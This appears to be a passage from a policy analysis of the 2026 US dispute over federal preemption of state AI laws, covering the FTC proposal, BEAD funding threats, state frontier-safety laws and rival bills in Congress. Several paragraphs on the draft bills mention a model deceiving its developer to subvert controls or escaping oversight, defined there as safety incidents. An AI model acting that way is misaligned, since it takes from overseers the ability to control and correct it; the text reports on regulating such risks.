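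The Federal Trade Commission published only a proposal, on 1 July, almost four months late. The FTC (2026) argued that companies may break federal law by deceiving consumers if they distort their models' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends. It said that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The proposal also targeted the revised Colorado law, so the revision had not ended the federal government's objections. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reported that even training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory answers might be a violation.

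The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) concedes that a company may be able to avoid deceiving consumers by telling them truthfully what its model aims to do. This weakens the FTC's case for preemption. If such disclosure is enough, a company could adjust its model to comply with Colorado's law, disclose this, and comply with federal law too, so the two laws would not directly conflict. The law firm BCLP says in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) that a policy statement is also normally the least binding kind of agency guidance.

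Civil liberties groups opposed the proposal for a different reason. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) wrote that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". The FTC closed its consultation on 31 July, the last step in the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026).

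The third missed item was the notice linking BEAD money to state AI laws. About $20 billion was at stake, the money left in the programme after states had planned their networks. Arielle Roth, who runs the agency in charge of BEAD, told a House subcommittee on 30 June that there was "no final decision" on the notice and that guidance on the money would come "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). The threat therefore remained, but no state had lost money over an AI law by then.

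A separate BEAD dispute concerns state broadband laws. Condition 50 of the grant terms, which the agency added in autumn 2025, stops states from enforcing these laws against internet providers that receive BEAD money. According to Dayen (2026), in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*, the restriction would last 14 years in California and cover rules on affordability, reliability and net neutrality. That description does not include AI laws. California accepted its $1.4 billion in early November but told the Commerce Department that the terms were vague and did not override state law. This did not change the administration's position, according to Neenan (2026), in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*.

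The White House also put informal pressure on states. Axios reported in April that the White House was intervening in Republican states to change AI bills it disliked, and called the approach "whack-a-mole". This informal pressure may matter more than the missed deadlines, because it needs no legal basis and leaves little public record.

### What the states passed

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, shortly after Trump signed his order. The act applies from 1 January 2027 to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

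Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The auditors check whether a company complies with its own safety policies. The bill passed with nearly unanimous support from both parties. Its sponsor, the Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen, responded to Trump's threat by saying that Illinois is "pretty independent."

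The overall numbers fell slightly. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, compared the laws that states had enacted by 1 July in each year:

| | By 1 July 2025 | By 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI laws | 121 | 109 |
| States with at least one new AI law | 39 | 29 |
| Data centre laws | 27 | 28 |

The drop, particularly in the number of states, does not necessarily show deterrence. Ten of the 21 states without a new AI law were still in session, including California. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, which could explain up to four of the ten states by which the total fell. The number of bills rose, including bills by Republicans, according to Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted by ABC News.

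If the BEAD threat were working, states with more money at risk should have been less likely to pass AI laws. The evidence for that pattern depends on California. States without a new AI law had an average of $921 million in BEAD funding, against $742 million for those with one, but Brennen calculated that a single California law would change the averages to $780 million for states without a law and $874 million for those with one. Party control also made little difference. About 61% of the states under full Republican control had passed an AI law, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control.

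Federal pressure could also change which AI laws states pass, even if the number stays the same. Brennen found a shift toward child safety, data centres and consumer protection, and a "near total collapse" of broad laws against algorithmic discrimination. This fits the December order, which protected state laws on child safety and data centres and attacked those on algorithmic discrimination. He cautioned that child safety and data centres would have attracted attention anyway. Discrimination laws had also run into difficulty before the order, as Colorado's history shows.

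Republican states did not consistently regulate AI more lightly than Democratic ones. Fourteen states enacted laws on companion chatbots or similar products in 2026, and eight of those states were under full Republican control. Tennessee's law was perhaps the harshest. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) says that the law made it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to simulate human conversation or provide emotional support, and let people sue for $150,000 in damages. Engine lobbies for start-ups, so it has an interest in describing the law as broadly as possible.

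### Federalism and the patchwork

The states argue that, under the Constitution, protecting residents is their job unless Congress validly takes it away. This argument has support in both parties, as governors and attorneys general had shown by opposing the 2025 moratorium. Doris Matsui, a California Democrat in the House, applied it to BEAD, telling Roth that Congress created the programme to connect people to the internet and "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI".

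States also have a practical argument that they can respond to new harms while Congress is deadlocked. Colorado is a mixed example. Its first AI law was bad enough that its own attorney general wanted to fix it, and the legislature took two years to do so, but it finished before the law took effect. A mistake in a preemptive federal law would apply everywhere, and states could not try an alternative.

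The administration replies with the December order's complaints about interstate commerce and compliance costs, which the January memo repeats. Polis and Weiser had themselves complained of a "state-by-state patchwork". The law firm Epstein Becker Green told clients in its *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2026) to plan for fifty regulatory frameworks because preemption was unlikely in the near term.

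The compliance argument is weakest for frontier safety laws. New York's revenue threshold excludes start-ups, and Illinois borrowed much of its law from California and New York, so a company that already follows those two has less to add. The argument is stronger for chatbot laws, which small companies may also have to follow. Most of the new chatbot laws build on earlier ones in California and New York, but they differ on age verification and parental supervision. Even a start-up that can afford to add a warning label in every state may not be able to risk a felony charge in Tennessee.

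## The dispute in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of the preemption that the March recommendation asked for. Several members drafted bills that would override some state AI laws, but they paired preemption with duties on AI companies that the White House had not requested. They had a practical reason to do so. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats, so they needed Democrats. (The 2025 moratorium avoided this problem because a budget bill can pass with a simple majority.)

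### Blackburn's draft

Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, released a discussion draft on 18 March, two days before the White House published its recommendation. She named it the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, but it was much stricter on the industry than the recommendation from Trump's advisers. It would give AI developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to protect their users from foreseeable harm. Section 230, the law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, would expire. Training a model on copyrighted work without permission would not count as fair use.

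Blackburn's proposal would preempt only state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risks and most state laws on AI replicas of people. It would leave generally applicable laws in place. The March recommendation goes much further, since it would stop states from regulating AI development at all.

The two documents also conflict on copyright and liability. The White House wants to leave copyright to the courts, and a general duty of care is close to the open-ended liability it warned against. But Blackburn and the White House both called for protections for children and were open to a federal law on replicas, which gave them something to negotiate over.

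### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Two more House members from each party joined them. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the bill would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. States could still regulate the use and deployment of models.

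Trahan's office listed some of the state laws the bill would preempt, including California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of a California law on watermarks. Her office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", though Roll Call noted that the bill does not distinguish this from preemption. The law firm DLA Piper also concluded, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that the bill could preempt all three. The term "federalized" is partly accurate, because developers would owe similar duties under federal law and state attorneys general could enforce them.

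Those duties are the draft's largest departure from the March recommendation, which included no safety requirements for frontier developers. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish frameworks for handling catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The frameworks would have to cover the security of model weights (the files that make up a trained model) and the risk that a model used inside the company escapes oversight. Fines could reach $1 million a day. Large developers would also face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

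The federal rules would be weaker in some respects than the state laws they replaced. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft, unlike the state laws, did not count a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls as a critical safety incident. The draft was stricter in another respect, because an event could count as a critical incident before anyone had suffered harm.

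Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies. But the louder opposition came from people who wanted stricter regulation. Labour unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, though three of their colleagues had helped release it. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. His group had already begun advertising in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

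Some of the criticism exaggerated how much state law the draft would override. The Tech Times headline refers to a freeze on state consumer protections, but most consumer laws concern the use of a product, which the draft left to the states. Safety groups replied that the provision would override more in practice than its wording suggested. Their concern was reasonable, because a rule about a chatbot's behaviour may require its developer to train it differently, and the developer could then argue in court that the rule regulates development.

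Bullock (2026) made the more careful objection in *Congress Should Do Something*. He considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance as written. He wanted Congress to fix it rather than drop it. This suggests that safety advocates might have accepted some preemption on the right terms, and that the breadth of the clause was a bigger obstacle than preemption itself.

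### The June trade offer

The White House was meanwhile looking for a different deal in the Senate. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 June that Blackburn was leading negotiations on a package that would override state AI laws and also enact three measures she wanted:

- the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would make online platforms take reasonable steps to reduce harm to minors;
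- the NO FAKES Act, which would restrict unauthorised digital replicas;
- age verification requirements.

It is unclear how much state law Blackburn was offering to override. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, described a three-year block on state AI regulation. Blackburn's office spoke of "subject-matter" preemption, which suggests that states would lose authority only over the subjects covered by the package, and Blackburn promised no "blanket preemption". The negotiators had not finished the text, so each description may reflect what one side hoped for.

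Blackburn had good reasons to make a deal. IAPP's *The plan to trade kids safety rules for AI preemption* explains that a legislative victory would help her campaign for governor of Tennessee, as would an endorsement from Trump, who had not picked a favourite. For the White House, the age checks and the replica law made the package closer to the March recommendation than the Obernolte–Trahan draft was. The Senate version of KOSA was a difficulty because it contains a duty of care, as Blackburn's March draft did.

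Some people who liked one half of the trade still opposed it. Children's safety groups were uncomfortable with preempting state laws, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026). The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, wanted relief from state AI rules but called preemption on these terms a "Pyrrhic victory" because Americans would give up their freedom to speak online in exchange. The technology think tank ITIF objected to the pairing itself and wanted Congress to handle the issues separately, as the title of *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children's Safety* (2026) indicates.

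By 24 June the talks were in trouble. Axios reported that White House factions disagreed about how broadly to preempt state laws, and that the House and Senate remained far apart. That week the House Energy and Commerce Committee published its own children's package, with a version of KOSA that had no duty of care. Blackburn had asked specifically for the Senate version, so even an agreement between her and the White House on preemption would not have been enough.

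### The administration changes course

The White House was also becoming more willing to intervene in the release of AI models. Bullock dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities. For months before that, he writes, officials had dismissed national security concerns about AI and dealt with the subject mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws.

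In early June Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to new frontier models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

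This is hard to reconcile with the March recommendation. The White House had told Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI, and Sacks was warning against "an FDA for AI" in the same month that the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models off the market. The administration could reply that it used an existing department's powers and created no new regulator. But Kratsios had argued that developers needed certainty, and a published state law gives them more of it than an official's discretion over releases. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that outsiders could not find out how the voluntary framework worked.

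The administration later asked companies for audits too. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the White House's SI Force had set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. The White House's March recommendation had left out such audits, and by December Illinois had already put them into law.

### The FRONTIER Act

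Trahan had signalled on 9 June that she was open to changes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026). On 23 July she and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with the same four colleagues as co-sponsors. The bill kept the June draft's frontier safety core and dropped much of the rest. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that seven weeks from discussion draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject.

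The new bill's preemption was much narrower. As Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains, federal rules would override state laws on incident reports, risk disclosures and third-party audits of frontier models. California, New York and Illinois would still lose the main parts of their frontier laws, which deal with these matters. But states could generally still regulate how AI is deployed and used. They could also pass other rules on AI development, which the June draft would have blocked for three years.

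The bill was stronger on the federal side. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write rules, receive incident reports and license the independent verification organisations that audit developers. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the Under Secretary would have 180 days for each of three sets of rules, including the minimum requirements for a company's safety framework. The new definition of a critical safety incident also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This closed the gap the Future of Privacy Forum had found in the June draft.

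The bill would therefore preempt less state law and impose more regulation than the March recommendation proposed. It would give a new officer power to make rules for AI developers. Although the officer would sit in an existing department, the position is close to what the White House had asked Congress not to create.

The changes won over some critics. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, endorsed the bill. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Trahan said she had worked with the group on its criticisms of the June draft and credited such feedback for much of the bill's strength. Fathom and the Alliance for a Better Future also supported the bill, according to Capitol Releases. Fathom's support is less surprising than Public Knowledge's, since the bill would create the kind of competitive market of independent verifiers that Fathom wants.

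### Deadlock in September

Interest in AI legislation rose sharply in September, but Congress passed none. Members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). In the Senate, Josh Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their safety bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was about to introduce a bill for an AI "kill switch", and Bernie Sanders of Vermont wanted to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). Senators said that none of these proposals was advancing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

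Another group of senators was negotiating a draft that would override state AI laws but impose much stricter federal rules. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that AI companies would owe a duty of care and that the government could block unsafe models. The White House would get the preemption it had wanted since 2025, but it would have to accept this federal power to stop releases. That trade would have looked absurd in March, but after the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic, it would partly have written into law what the administration was already doing.

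House committees were more productive, approving 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). On 16 September, Trahan and the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee in September.

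Most of the serious proposals had support from both parties or were the subject of talks between them, so the deadlock was not simply partisan. Members disagreed about what states should give up and what companies should have to do in return. Republican leaders also controlled the floor and had little reason, just before an election, to bring up a bill that the White House might dislike.

### Industry's part

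AI companies and investors spent heavily to elect members who favoured preemption. Leading the Future, a super PAC that wanted a single national framework instead of state laws, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on campaigns but may not coordinate with candidates. The group's backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

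The industry was divided. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that opposed preemption unless Congress also enacted strong federal safeguards. The effect of either side's spending is unclear. Preemption lost support in Congress over the year, but it might have lost it faster without Leading the Future, and incidents such as the release of Mythos probably mattered more. Transformer, a newsletter by Hashim and colleagues, predicts that AI spending in the 2028 campaign will far exceed that of the 2026 midterms.

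Anthropic then drew criticism for a preemption clause in its own bill. On 16 October Politico published the confidential bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), outside evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of this clause was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

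Anthropic's bill is compatible in principle with the position of the group the company funded, which accepted preemption in exchange for strong safeguards. But safety advocates considered the bill's safeguards weaker than those in the main bill already before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, which required licensed verifiers, for example. The leaked bill was still more demanding than the March recommendation, because it gave the government a way to stop a release.

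### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and will take control in January 2027. Bills that the current Republican-led Congress has not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

By 4 December Congress had three main proposals on frontier AI. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a "remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". They describe the main differences:

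| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat | Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval required before release | Binding standards, and power to block release |

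The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the furthest from the March recommendation. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep humans in charge of AI research. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, a liability that the recommendation's third-party clause does not rule out. Most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues see as the draft's biggest problem.

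Trahan had by then stopped seeking to preempt stronger state laws. In June she had proposed barring states from regulating AI development for three years. In July she narrowed the ban to state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, and in the revised FRONTIER Act the federal rules became a minimum that states may exceed. Her critics influenced the July version, as she said herself. Her reasons for the last change are less clear. The midterm result may have contributed, since Democrats no longer had to offer preemption to get a bill onto the House floor.

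The change reduced Republican support for the bill. The July version had three Republican sponsors, but Obernolte has not formally joined the revised one, though Trahan says the two are still talking. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three proposals with Republican backing, from a single member. Democrats can keep preemption off the floor from January, but to enact a federal minimum they will need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes to reach the two-thirds majority in both chambers that overrides a veto.
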